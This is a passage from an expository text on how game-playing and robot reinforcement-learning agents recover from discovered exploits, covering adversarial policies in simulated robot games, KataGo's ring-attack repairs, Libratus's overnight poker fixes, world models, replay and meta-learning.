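Even without the credit problem, wins and losses are noisy measurements. At the exploited runner's win rate of 14%, a batch of 33 games contains between four and five wins on average, but anything from one to nine would be unremarkable. Now suppose that an update has raised the win rate to 15%. The standard error of the difference between two versions, each tested over n games, is

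$$\sqrt{\frac{0.14 \times 0.86 + 0.15 \times 0.85}{n}} \approx \frac{0.498}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The difference of 0.01 equals two standard errors when n is about 10,000, so the comparison takes about 10,000 games with each version. A rise from 14% to 24% would need only about 120 games with each. Policy-gradient training takes many steps without testing each one this way. These steps are only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, so the method relies on the errors cancelling out.

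The data also go out of date, because the gradient formula averages over games played by the current policy, and after an update the recorded games come from an older one. Weighting each game by the ratio of its probabilities under the new and old policies would correct for this, but that ratio is a product over all the actions. If an update makes each of 500 actions 1% more likely, the game's weight becomes 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, and a few games dominate the average. PPO instead corrects each action separately and removes the incentive to change its probability by more than 20% in one round of updates. Gleave and colleagues' version made four passes over each batch before discarding it.

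Finally, an agent cannot reinforce a reply that it never tries. Suppose only one reply beats the exploit, and the agent chooses it with probability p. If a single weight controls that choice through a logistic function, and a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the expected gradient is p(1 − p). At p = 1/2 this is 0.25. At p = 1/10,000 it is about 0.0001, or 2,500 times smaller. At that rate, the winning reply takes 10,000 games on average to appear, and there is a 37% chance that it will not have appeared by then. One small update barely changes p, so after its first success the agent still has to find the reply again by chance.

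The number of games needed varies greatly between exploits. The exploited runner still won some of its games, so it had successes to reinforce from the start. An agent that loses every game has no successes to reinforce, so its updates can only make the actions it took less likely.

### Forty thousand games in eight hours

Each robot adversary needed 20 million time steps of training, which is 40,000 games at 500 steps a game. Gleave told Filan this was reasonably efficient for deep reinforcement learning. Eight copies of the simulator running at once played all 40,000 games in about eight hours, but an agent that met its attacker ten times a day would need 11 years to play that many.

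The methods that make repair practical therefore either move the games somewhere cheaper or extract more from each live one.

A simulator can supply the many games that reinforcement learning needs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends PPO-style methods where simulation takes few resources. It describes a system that learned to walk with PPO in thousands of simulated robots at once before running on real hardware. But a simulator may differ from the world. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that plays Atari video games by watching a screen through a camera and moving a real joystick. They found that even small differences between the conditions in which a policy is learned and those in which it is used can greatly reduce its performance. A repair that works in simulation may therefore fail on the robot, even if the simulated attacker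 is accurate.

One response is to start training in simulation and continue on the real machine. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 such training runs on three kinds of robot. The study found that a set of standard design choices made learning stable across tasks, but that some widely used default settings can be harmful.

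### Learning a model of the environment

If no simulator exists, the agent can learn one. This model, often called a world model, is a network that predicts the next observation and reward from the current situation and an action. The agent collects some real experience, trains the model on it, and then practises against the model's predictions.

*FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) applied this to defending a computer network. The defender watches eight machines running real software on a cloud service, with scripted users and attackers. Every five seconds it receives security alerts and other signals, and can isolate a machine, restart it, watch it more closely, plant a decoy or do nothing. An episode lasts 100 steps, or about eight minutes. The reward penalises both the attacker's progress and any disruption to users.

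The system repeatedly plays one episode in each of eight copies of the network, fits its model to all the stored data, simulates 30-step sequences from situations it has seen, and updates the policy on those sequences. Training lasted three days on one graphics processor. Eight copies running without a pause could complete about 4,100 episodes in that time, but the actual number must be lower because restoring the machines between episodes takes 35 to 90 seconds. Collecting the same experience with a single network would take 24 days.

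The cautious attacker withdraws from a machine at the first sign of a trap, while the opportunistic one often carries on. A lower final penalty per episode is better.

| Defender | Cautious attacker | Opportunistic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | 48 | 38 |
| Learned model without its two additions | 78 | 58 |
| Rainbow (no environment model) | 102 | 76 |
| IQN (no environment model) | 118 | 84 |
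| Hand-written rules | 138 | 88 |
| No defence | 178 | 285 |

One of the two additions separates user activity from the effects of the defender's actions, and the other infers the attacker's habits. To train the second, Du and Kiekintveld used a record of the attacker's actual actions, which the rival methods did not receive and a defender in a real attack would often lack. The version without the additions needs no such record. Against the cautious attacker, it still beat Rainbow by 24 points, compared with 54 for FOE-Dreamer, so the learned model helps by itself.

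This is good evidence that a defender can learn in days on a running network, but it doesn't test recovery, because the defender was learning its job for the first time. It learned against two attackers with fixed rules, and Du and Kiekintveld did not test it against unfamiliar attackers or attackers that learn.

Errors in a learned model can also mislead the policy. Xue, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldSample*, point out that small errors accumulate when the critic learns from imagined experience. If ε_k is the model's error k steps ahead, the resulting error in the predicted value is approximately

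$$\Delta Q \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \epsilon_k\right].$$

A learned model can save live experience or make training slower, depending on how heavily the policy relies on it. With γ = 0.99, a constant error of 0.01 per step adds up to 1, as much as a whole win. Xue and colleagues limit this error by generating imagined sequences close to real ones, and by using fewer of them while the policy is still uncertain. On five tasks with a real robot arm, their method raised average success from 56% to 82% compared with HIL-SERL, a leading method without a learned model, and reduced training from 83 minutes to 64. In the same comparison, WMPO, which uses its learned model as a simulator, took 547 minutes on average and reached 69%.

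The model also needs experience of the kind of situation it has to predict. In Xue and colleagues' tests, human demonstrations alone improved a model's predictions only a little, while recordings of the robot's own attempts, including failures, improved them greatly. Similarly, a model trained only on normal games would have little basis for predicting games in which an opponent exploits the agent.

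### Using old data again

Some algorithms learn from each time step many times. They estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. After a step that leads to state s′ with reward r, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

This target does not depend on which policy chose the action, so an old step remains useful after the policy changes. The algorithm keeps past steps in a replay buffer and draws on them repeatedly. In a game with an opponent, however, the next state also depends on what the opponent does. If the attacker changes its behaviour, the buffer will still contain steps that were accurate when recorded but reflect how the attacker used to play.

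The replay ratio is the number of updates per new time step. The original deep Q-network of the 2010s made one update every four steps, while the recent algorithm BBF (Bigger, Better, Faster) does best with eight updates per step. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) combined five BBF networks, each learning from its own sample of the data, and averaged their estimates to reduce noise. The combination was tested on 26 Atari games with 100,000 time steps per game, roughly two hours of human play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1, it scored 0.96 and a single BBF network 0.84, though the combination took about eight times as much processor time. One very large network, with about as many weights as the five together, scored only 0.72, so size alone does not explain the gain.

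Those 100,000 steps are 0.5% of what each robot adversary used. The comparison makes the Atari result look too good, because the benchmark includes only games that require no advanced exploration. The benchmark therefore largely leaves out the steps spent waiting for a rare winning reply, which may be the largest part of the training an exploited agent needs.

### Robots that learn in under an hour

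Real robots give the closest measure of how long live learning now takes, because nobody can speed up a physical arm. *Physical AI* describes a four-legged robot that learned to stand and walk in one hour with a learned model, and *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) cites an earlier one that learned to walk forward in 20 minutes. Recent work has extended this speed from walking to precise tasks such as inserting and assembling parts, usually by starting from a partly trained policy.

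In *VLA-Precision*, Su, Shen and colleagues (2026) started with a large network pretrained on images, language and robot movements. They trained it to imitate demonstrations of each task, then let it practise on the real robot while a person corrected its mistakes. During practice, the algorithm changes only a small set of added weights. At first it relies mainly on imitating successful and corrected actions, and it gives the critic more influence as the critic's estimates improve. On nine chemistry tasks, mean success reached 98.3% after 45.8 minutes of training per task. At 27.6 seconds per episode, that is enough time for about 100 attempts. The table compares this result with those Su and colleagues report for other methods, and with the one from Xue and colleagues.

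| Method | Result | Experience per task |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-Precision | 98.3% mean success | 45.8 minutes |
| ConRFT | 96.3% mean success | 45–90 minutes |
| WorldSample | 82% mean success | 64 minutes |
| HIL-SERL | near-perfect success | 1–2.5 hours |
| RL Token | critical phases up to 3 times faster | 400–1,000 episodes |
| π*0.6 | over 90% success on most tasks | over 1,000 attempts |

The tasks differ, so the table is not a ranking. HIL-SERL, near-perfect in its own tests, averaged 56% success on the tasks that Xue and colleagues chose. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much success depends on the range of situations. On a simulated task, HIL-SERL's success rate fell from 94% to 2% when a narrow range of starting positions was widened. The success rate of a related method without human corrections fell from 84% to zero.

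That result matters for exploits because an attacker looks for situations that training did not cover. The same study also suggests a remedy. Ankile and colleagues found that a quarter of the starting positions accounted for 95% of the failures of a policy that succeeded 86% of the time. Their method therefore returns the robot to positions where it has just failed, and a person demonstrates the task from there if necessary. The remaining attempts start from positions far from any already tried. Combined with a critic that learns from both failures and successes, this raised final success on three real tasks by 10 to 34 percentage points over a standard method that only imitates human corrections.

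An exploit is an extreme case of concentrated failure, so replaying it should teach the agent more per game than playing whichever opponent comes next. A hundred attempts would also fit within the budget of the robot goalkeeper described earlier. However, in the fastest of these systems, a person supplied the missing behaviour, so the system didn't have to discover it by chance. The robot that handled objects on a table also had no opponent trying to make it fail.

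### Libratus and its overnight repairs

Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, is the best-documented case of a program repairing its weaknesses during a contest, and it needed no extra live games to do so. In January 2017, it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four leading professionals. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes how it found replies to the professionals' bets each night and used them in later play.

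The game was two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which a player may bet any whole number of dollars up to a stack of $20,000. It has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to calculate an action for each. Before the match, Libratus solved a simplified version that allowed only certain bet sizes and grouped similar hands in the later rounds, leaving about 10¹² decision points. The solution, called the blueprint, was an approximate Nash equilibrium. In the last two of the four betting rounds, Libratus replaced the blueprint with a more detailed solution calculated during the hand.

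Libratus had a known weakness in the early rounds. If an opponent bet an amount outside the simplified game, Libratus rounded it to a nearby size and replied to that. Treating $101 as $100 does little harm, but the right reply to $150 may differ considerably from the reply to either $100 or $200. Brown and Sandholm measured the effect of rounding in a small version of poker where they could calculate exploitability exactly. They used thousandths of a big blind, which is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. A program that rounded an unfamiliar bet was exploitable for 1,465 thousandths per hand, compared with 119 for one that calculated a specific reply.

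Each evening, Libratus chose three of the first-round bet sizes that the four professionals had used that day, favoring sizes that were common and far from the nearest size in its blueprint. A supercomputer then calculated how to play after each of those bets. If the calculation had converged well enough by morning, Libratus added the new strategy to the blueprint and used it whenever someone made that bet or a similar one. It could typically fix three of these gaps in 24 hours. Large ones sometimes took longer, according to *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world* (Aupperlee, 2017).

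This procedure counted the professionals' bets, regardless of whether they had won with them. That was much easier than working out from a day's results which bet was causing trouble, because the results were so noisy. Libratus finished ahead by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, but the statistical significance that Brown and Sandholm report implies a standard error of about 180 thousandths for a single day's 6,000 hands. One day's results therefore could not reliably show even which side was better.

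### Why known rules replaced live play

Libratus could calculate its repairs because the rules of poker specify everything that happens after a bet except the players' choices. The program could deal itself any cards, try any action and work out who won. It solved the simplified game with a form of counterfactual regret minimisation, which keeps a running regret for each action at each decision point. In every simulated hand, one player explores all its available actions. If action a would have earned v(a), and the current strategy chooses action c with probability σ(c), the update is

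$$R(a) \leftarrow R(a) + v(a) - \sum_{c} \sigma(c)\, v(c).$$

Suppose the player faces a bet and currently folds, calls or raises with equal probability. It tries all three actions in one simulated hand, where folding would lose $100, calling would win $50 and raising would lose $25. The average is a loss of $25, so the regrets change by −75, +75 and 0. Under the most common rule, which chooses actions in proportion to their positive regret, a player starting from zero regrets would call the next time. A policy-gradient learner would have tried only one action in that hand, and might have needed many hands to discover that calling was better.

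Libratus also did not need to imitate the professionals. It improved its own strategy and a simulated opponent's together, and the average of the two players' strategies approached an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm stress that the resulting repair works against any opponent who makes the bet. In Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* (2017), Sandholm explained that earlier poker programs had usually used learning to exploit their opponents' mistakes, whereas Libratus fixed its own. A program that adjusts to exploit one player can become exploitable by another.

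A new reply can still weaken a strategy if it ignores the rest of it. In poker, the right way to play one situation depends on how the player would have acted in others, because those choices determine which hands the player might hold. Libratus accounted for this in the solver it used during a hand, and it modelled its overnight calculations on that solver. For each hand the simulated opponent might hold, the solver lets the opponent either play against the new strategy or take the amount it would have expected under the old one. The solver then looks for a strategy that makes playing no more attractive than taking that amount. Brown and Sandholm prove that if their estimates of the opponent's prospects are off by at most Δ, the result is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best possible strategy for those situations.

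In their small-scale tests on one simplified poker game, the original strategy was exploitable for 41.3 units per hand. A new strategy calculated without the safeguard was exploitable for 397, and one calculated with it for 9.84. An agent could therefore repair a local mistake and become almost ten times as exploitable overall. In another of the games, the method without the safeguard did better than the one with it, so an experiment on a single game might not have revealed the danger.

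The professionals felt that the repairs were working. They studied the day's hands together each night, and one of them, Dong Kim, told Aupperlee that "we were literally one step behind Libratus every day". But Kim added that some of the weaknesses they thought they had found may never have existed. Nobody played a comparable match with the overnight repairs switched off, so how much the repairs contributed to the victory is unknown. Calculating replies during the hand clearly contributed, since in tests against an earlier champion program the blueprint lost slightly without it and won clearly with it.

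The repairs took a lot of computing. Brown and Sandholm's shorter paper, *Libratus* (2017), reports that self-improvement used about 3 million core hours (a core hour is one processor core running for an hour). Three repairs a night over 20 days would be at most 60 repairs, or an average of at least 50,000 core hours each, compared with about 32 core hours to train a robot adversary.

This kind of repair requires more than known rules. Libratus also had a method for solving the part of the game that contained the gap, and it was designed to look for a particular kind of gap. The robots' developers had an exact simulator of their games, and KataGo's developer knew the rules of Go, but neither had a practical way to calculate an equilibrium reply. They had to train their neural networks further against the exploit.

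## Retraining against a discovered exploit

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained network on new data. In the robot games and in Go, fine-tuning an agent against a particular attack stopped that attack, but researchers then trained new adversaries that beat the fine-tuned agents.

### Teaching the runner to face a fallen opponent

Gleave and colleagues tried two repairs on the runner in You Shall Not Pass, where the adversary wins by lying in a contorted position. One repair trained the runner against that adversary alone. The other trained it against either the adversary or the normal blocker, picked at random for each episode. Both used the same procedure that had trained the adversary, so each took 20 million time steps.

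Both repairs cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%. The runner that practised only against the adversary forgot how to play against the normal blocker. Mixed training preserved most of that skill, although the normal blocker still won more often than before. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner relied on cues that help against a normal opponent but are easy for an attacker to manipulate. If so, part of the lost skill depended on the same cues that caused the weakness, and no repair could have removed the weakness without losing that part of the skill.

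The researchers then froze each repaired runner and trained a new adversary against it. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. They too lie on the ground, but they trip the runner, whereas the first adversary made it fall without touching it. Gleave and colleagues still count this as progress, because the repaired runners no longer seem to fall merely from observing their opponent.

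### Why training on an exploit erases other skills

A network uses the same weights against every opponent. If the runner practises only against a fallen adversary, training can therefore make it worse against a standing blocker without lowering its reward.

A simplified model with a single weight shows how mixing in normal games helps. Suppose the old policy was already at a local optimum for normal play. Changing the weight by a distance d then lowers normal performance by about ½hd², where h describes how sharply performance falls away from the optimum. Small changes cost almost nothing, but doubling the distance quadruples the damage. Suppose also that performance against the adversary improves by g for each unit of distance, and that a share m of the training consists of normal games. Training stops moving the weight when the two effects balance:

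$$(1-m)\,g = m\,h\,d, \qquad d = \frac{1-m}{m}\cdot\frac{g}{h}.$$

With no normal games, nothing limits d. Raising the share of normal games from 50% to 82% shrinks d to about a fifth and the damage to normal play to about a twentieth, but it also reduces what the agent learns about the exploit. The trade-off can be milder in a real network, which has millions of weights, because some changes to them may help against one opponent without affecting play against another.

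Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned KataGo on a mixture of 82% self-play games and 18% games against an adversary. Self-play made up about 90% of the training data, because both sides of a self-play game supply data. In preliminary tests, mixtures with 80% self-play data or less often made the network much weaker against its former self, while those with 95% or more slowed the repair. The researchers also cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a tenth of KataGo's default, because the default caused a large initial drop in strength. These precautions limited the forgetting but did not prevent it. After nine rounds of repair, the original network beat the repaired one in 66% of games when both searched 4,096 positions per move.

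The type of training may also matter. In supervised training, the network learns to imitate a correct reply that someone supplies. In the earlier example of a rarely chosen winning reply, reinforcement learning pushed the weight by p(1 − p) on average, where p was the probability of choosing the reply. Supervised training would push it by 1 − p, because the agent does not have to try the reply first. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, the supervised push is 10,000 times as strong. Supervised training can therefore teach an unfamiliar reply much sooner, but it may also move the network further from its old policy. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens replies that the agent already gives, which is a reason to expect less forgetting. However, the runner learned its repair entirely through reinforcement learning and still forgot how to face the normal blocker.

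### More opponents and longer training periods

An agent trained against one adversary may still be vulnerable to the next, so training against many might cover more of the possible attacks. Czempin and Gleave tested this in 2022 by training agents against populations of opponents in two simple simulated games. They measured robustness by how many time steps a new attacker needed to learn to exploit the agent. Attackers needed more steps against population-trained agents, and larger populations tended to give more protection, though the agents remained exploitable.

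An internship project at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, tried a related method in which the runner and its adversary took turns training while the other was frozen, with each turn longer than the last. Longer turns should give each side time to find a strong reply before its opponent changes. When the runner faced one adversary and the normal blocker equally often, the win rates swung back and forth at first and then settled. But runners trained with longer turns were no more robust than those trained with shorter ones.

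Results were worse with more opponents. A runner that trained against five adversaries and the normal blocker usually lost, perhaps because a network of the same size had to learn six different defences. This version also rewarded the players for acting more randomly, which may partly explain the losses. The project did find new kinds of attack, including an adversary that does the splits.

Training a population of opponents takes longer than training a single one, so it suits preparation before release better than urgent repair. It can still shorten a later recovery if it makes exploits hard enough to find that new ones are rare.

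### A ring of stones and two years of repairs

Go offers a longer record, because KataGo's developer kept repairing the program while researchers kept attacking it. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found an adversary that won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The first repair needed no training: the researchers added a fixed rule that forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. When the researchers repeated their attack on the patched program, they found the much more serious weakness involving rings of stones.

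In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. In the ring attack, the adversary first places a small group where KataGo will surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a closed loop, which the adversary then surrounds from outside. KataGo could save the loop by capturing the small group inside. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies the research, KataGo misses many opportunities to save its stones. Tseng and colleagues note that an amateur would find this simple defence virtually every time.

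In mid-December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from handwritten positions in which a ring attack was already under way. The program could then train on such positions without having to reach them by chance, and so few games should do little harm to its normal play. As online players found other kinds of ring, Wu added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

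The original adversary's win rate fell steadily. By May 2023, it won none of 50 games against a KataGo network that searched just 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of games when they searched 4,096 positions per move. It still captured rings, but built them slightly differently.

Tseng and colleagues then attacked KataGo's December 2023 network, which had received a year of training on ring positions. They trained two new attacks, one that used a ring and one that did not. In the second, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then needs to recapture one. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, which revives a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, well above the 64 that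 the researchers consider enough for superhuman play.

Wu added positions from both attacks to the training in February 2024. By May, the ring attack's win rate at 4,096 positions had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the other attack won none of 200 games at 512 positions. The researchers then trained another adversary that builds a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of its games against the May network. The table shows how the ring attack fared against successive networks.

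| KataGo network | Adversary's wins at 4,096 positions per move | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repairs | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

Each row pairs a network with an adversary trained to beat that network or a close relative. The rise after May 2023 does not show that the repairs made KataGo weaker, because the later adversaries had different amounts of training and different starting points. The oblong-ring adversary also beat the December 2023 network, and at high search levels it did better than the adversary trained for that network, so the weakness already existed and a better adversary exposed more of it.

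### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo was still adding stronger networks in March and April 2026, according to the update log on its training website, but the log does not mention ring attacks. The networks' ratings are a poor measure of the weakness because they come from games against other KataGo networks, which do not try to exploit it. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger type of network that KataGo introduced in May 2024, as it would have required changes to their attack software. Their results therefore do not show whether the current networks are still vulnerable.

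A human victory in July 2026 does not settle this either. 권 (2026) reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, for the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost his first game against KataGo but won the match two games to one. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), from the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, reports that Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. Shin won the second game with this head start and ordinary good play, using a long opening sequence to shrink the contested area and then protecting his lead. The expert who used the ring attack in 2022, by contrast, won after giving KataGo's side nine extra stones.

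### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's repairs used few special games and came months apart. Tseng and colleagues tested whether more intensive training would leave no new ring attacks to find. They started with the June 2022 network and the original ring adversary. In each round they fine-tuned KataGo until its win rate against the latest adversary stopped improving, then froze it and trained the adversary to beat the new version. They repeated this nine times.

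With 256 positions of search per move, each new version quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on. It also kept winning against the adversaries from earlier rounds, partly because the games from those rounds remained in its training data. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries are weak players.

The repairs took much less compute than the attacks. They used between 8 and 85 GPU-days per round (a GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day) and 282 in total. The attacks used between 238 and 1,195 per round and 5,114 in total, 18 times as much. The final adversary still won 59% of games against the final KataGo version at 4,096 positions per move and 42% at 65,536. No repair followed this last attack, so KataGo had not yet had a chance to respond to the new exploit when these win rates were measured.

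These figures are compatible with the finding that attackers need only a fraction of the victim's computation, because the two comparisons cover different amounts of training. The last adversary's entire training history used 26% as much computation as the final KataGo version's, which includes the years of self-play that made KataGo strong as well as the earlier rounds of attack and defence. The 18-to-1 ratio compares only the additional computation used for each repair and each new attack.

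For an agent that relies on recovering quickly, the additional costs matter more. With 100 processors and perfect scaling, a repair would take between 2 and 20 hours, and a new attack between 2 and 12 days. If the attacker began work only after each repair appeared, and the defender noticed each new exploit immediately, the agent would be vulnerable about 5% of the time:

$$\frac{282}{282 + 5{,}114} \approx 0.05.$$

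This estimate is probably too favourable to the defender. The researchers trained each version of KataGo by playing thousands of games against a copy of the adversary, while the owner of a deployed agent would usually have only records of the games it lost. Wu's method works from recorded positions, but the first repair took several hundred million training steps to have a large effect, in part because ring positions made up a small share of the games. An attacker could also train several adversaries against the same version and hold some in reserve, and a repair that stopped one might not stop the others.

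Separate attacks on the final version confirmed that the nine rounds had left other weaknesses. One new adversary started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet discovered the ring, and it had no access to the intermediate KataGo versions. Using less than 5% of the computation used to train the final version, it learned a complicated ring attack that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. The retraining had made a powerful new attack harder to find, at least for this adversary.

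### Why a differently shaped ring still works

All nine adversaries captured rings, but they varied the ring's size and position and the stones inside it. The second built a very large group inside the ring. The seventh and eighth used *ko* fights, in which the players take turns capturing single stones, and the ninth settled on a small diamond shape. A person who understood one of these attacks could almost certainly stop them all, but KataGo had to learn the defences separately.

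The training objective helps explain the difference. Fine-tuning rewards better results in training positions, and a network can achieve these by recognising particular shapes without learning the general rule that a surrounded ring needs rescuing. Once it wins 97% of its practice games, it has few losses left to learn from. The next adversary is then rewarded for exploiting whatever shapes the repair missed. Tseng and colleagues saw a sign of this when the adversary they trained against the December 2023 network built nearly the same inner shape every time. They suspect that KataGo's training had closed off most of the alternatives.

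Wu had suggested that KataGo's convolutional network might be to blame. This design combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, so it might judge the safety of a group by a local method that fails on large loops. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players, but an adapted ring adversary still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 positions per move. Even the original adversary, which had never played a program of this type, won 2.5% of games at 512 positions.

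That leaves self-play as a likely cause. Two copies of the same program misjudge rings in the same way, so neither is likely to build one to exploit the other. The transformer also learned from its own self-play games, which would explain why it shared the fault. But the experiment does not rule out that a different design, such as a much deeper transformer, would avoid the problem.

Defences for image classifiers have gone through a similar cycle. *Position* (2025) describes how adversarial training, which trains a classifier on altered images, countered attacks that alter an image in a single step. Attackers moved to several steps, defenders responded with a technique called defensive distillation, and attackers then broke that too, since they need only one route that a defence does not cover.

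Repairs that change software instead of network weights can also attract new attacks. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents wrote attacks and defences for two simulated robots, a self-driving car and a walking humanoid. Each robot went through eight generations, with five attackers and one shared defender per generation. The agents had 40 minutes per session for the car and 60 for the humanoid, far less than the Go repairs would take on one processor. Some defences worked, but other attacks kept getting through. In the humanoid's fifth and sixth generations, the attackers began to target the new defence. Each robot had only one run, so the experiment cannot show how often this would happen.

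### Searching longer instead of retraining

A program that searches can also respond to an exploit by searching for longer, which needs no new weights and could begin on the next move. KataGo's search follows possible sequences of moves and uses its network to evaluate the resulting positions, so a deeper search can find a capture that the network alone misses.

How much extra search helps depends on the attack. Raising the search from 512 to 4,096 positions per move cut the complicated ring attack's win rate from 81% to 4%, and another adversary's from 91% to 5%. Against the final adversary of the nine rounds, a sixteenfold increase from 4,096 positions only cut the win rate from 59% to 42%. The original attack won 82% of 50 games even when the unrepaired KataGo searched a million positions per move.

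The search has to look far enough ahead to find the capture, and it relies on the same faulty network to choose which moves to examine. To compare this with ordinary play, Tseng and colleagues measured how much extra search KataGo needs to beat a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. KataGo needed more extra search to beat the strongest adversaries, even though they are far weaker players than the copy.

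Longer search also increases the computation an attacker needs, because each practice game against the program requires more of it. One adversary needed slightly more than four times as much computation to succeed against a search of 1,024 positions per move as against one of 256. But an attacker can sometimes avoid this increase by practising against a shorter search. The final adversary of the nine rounds never practised against a search of more than 512 positions per move, and its method still worked at 65,536.

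Extra search is useful as a temporary measure for a deployed agent. After a suspicious loss, a Go program could search eight times longer, if the time limit allowed, while its developer prepared a fix. A robot that has to choose its next movement within a fraction of a second has much less time for extra search.

### When alternating training provably works

The failures in Go do not mean that alternating attack and defence must fail. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, the 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues that also studies attackers who stay close to normal behaviour, proves that a form of adversarial training converges to the most robust policy available to the victim. If θ stands for the victim's policy and φ for the attacker's, the goal is to solve

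$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\phi}\; J(\theta,\phi),$$

where J is the victim's expected reward. The victim looks for the policy with the best result against its worst opponent. The method makes the attacker learn much faster than the victim, so the attacker has nearly found its best response before the victim changes much.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why the victim should change its strategy in small steps. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses an average of 0.25 points per game to constant paper. If the player shifts 5 percentage points from rock to scissors, paper gains only 0.15, and no other reply gains more. Further small steps, each against the latest best reply, lead towards equal use of all three moves, which no opponent can exploit. Replacing all the rock with scissors at once would stop paper from winning, but the player would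 then lose 0.5 points per game to constant rock, twice the original loss.

The nine rounds in Go resembled this procedure but did not meet the conditions for its guarantee, which requires an attacker close to the best response at every stage and training that keeps visiting all the situations that matter. Tseng and colleagues believe that their adversaries in the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds became stuck on mediocre strategies, so KataGo spent the sixth, seventh and ninth rounds learning to beat weak attacks. KataGo also changed a great deal in each round instead of taking small steps against a constantly updated attacker. Finally, the proof applies to policies that can be adjusted separately in each situation, but a neural network shares its weights across positions, so a change that helps in one position can do harm in another.

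Some evidence also suggests that more rounds would help. Wang and colleagues found that their adversary needed more computation per percentage point of win rate against the repaired KataGo than against the original, and thought that much more adversarial training might eventually make an attack require too much computation to be practical. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might produce a full defence, and that the main obstacle is the computation needed to find them. Faster ways to generate varied attacks would let a developer do more of this training before release. Even a successful programme would take thousands of GPU-days, though, and an agent already losing to a new exploit would need a method that learns from far fewer games.

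## Training a policy to adapt in a few updates

Meta-learning aims to train an agent before release so that it can later repair a weakness in fewer games. The agent practises adapting to many tasks, and the training algorithm scores its performance after it adapts. For a game-playing agent, each opponent is a task. If the training works, the agent can improve its policy after a few games against a new opponent.

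*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced the best-known version, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). The agent still adapts by ordinary gradient steps, but MAML trains its starting weights so that one or a few of those steps improve its performance as much as possible.

### An update inside an update

Let J_i(θ) be the expected reward against opponent i of an agent with weights θ. MAML repeats two operations. In the inner update, the agent plays a few episodes against each of several opponents and takes a separate policy-gradient step for each one:

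$$\theta_i' = \theta + \alpha \nabla J_i(\theta).$$

The agent then plays more episodes with each adapted policy. The outer update uses these results to improve the starting weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta\, \nabla_\theta \sum_i J_i(\theta_i').$$

The step sizes are α and β. The algorithm discards the adapted weights and keeps only the new starting point. After release, the agent needs only the inner update.

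The outer update is harder to calculate than an ordinary gradient, because θ′ already contains a gradient. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta J_i(\theta_i') = \left(I + \alpha \nabla^2 J_i(\theta)\right) \nabla J_i(\theta_i').$$

The last factor is the direction that would improve the adapted policy. The bracket describes how the adapted weights change when the starting weights change. It contains second derivatives because changing the starting weights also changes the gradient that the inner update follows. For a network with a million weights, the matrix of second derivatives has a trillion entries, but the algorithm only needs the matrix's product with one vector, which takes an extra backward pass.

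An example with a single weight shows what this achieves. The best weight against opponent A is 0, and errors are expensive. The best weight against opponent B is 3, and errors are cheaper:

$$J_A(\theta) = -2\theta^2, \qquad J_B(\theta) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 3)^2.$$

The agent starts at θ = 1 with α = 0.2.

| | Opponent A | Opponent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward before adapting | −2 | −2 |
| Gradient at θ = 1 | −4 | 2 |
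| Adapted weight θ′ | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Reward after adapting | −0.08 | −1.28 |
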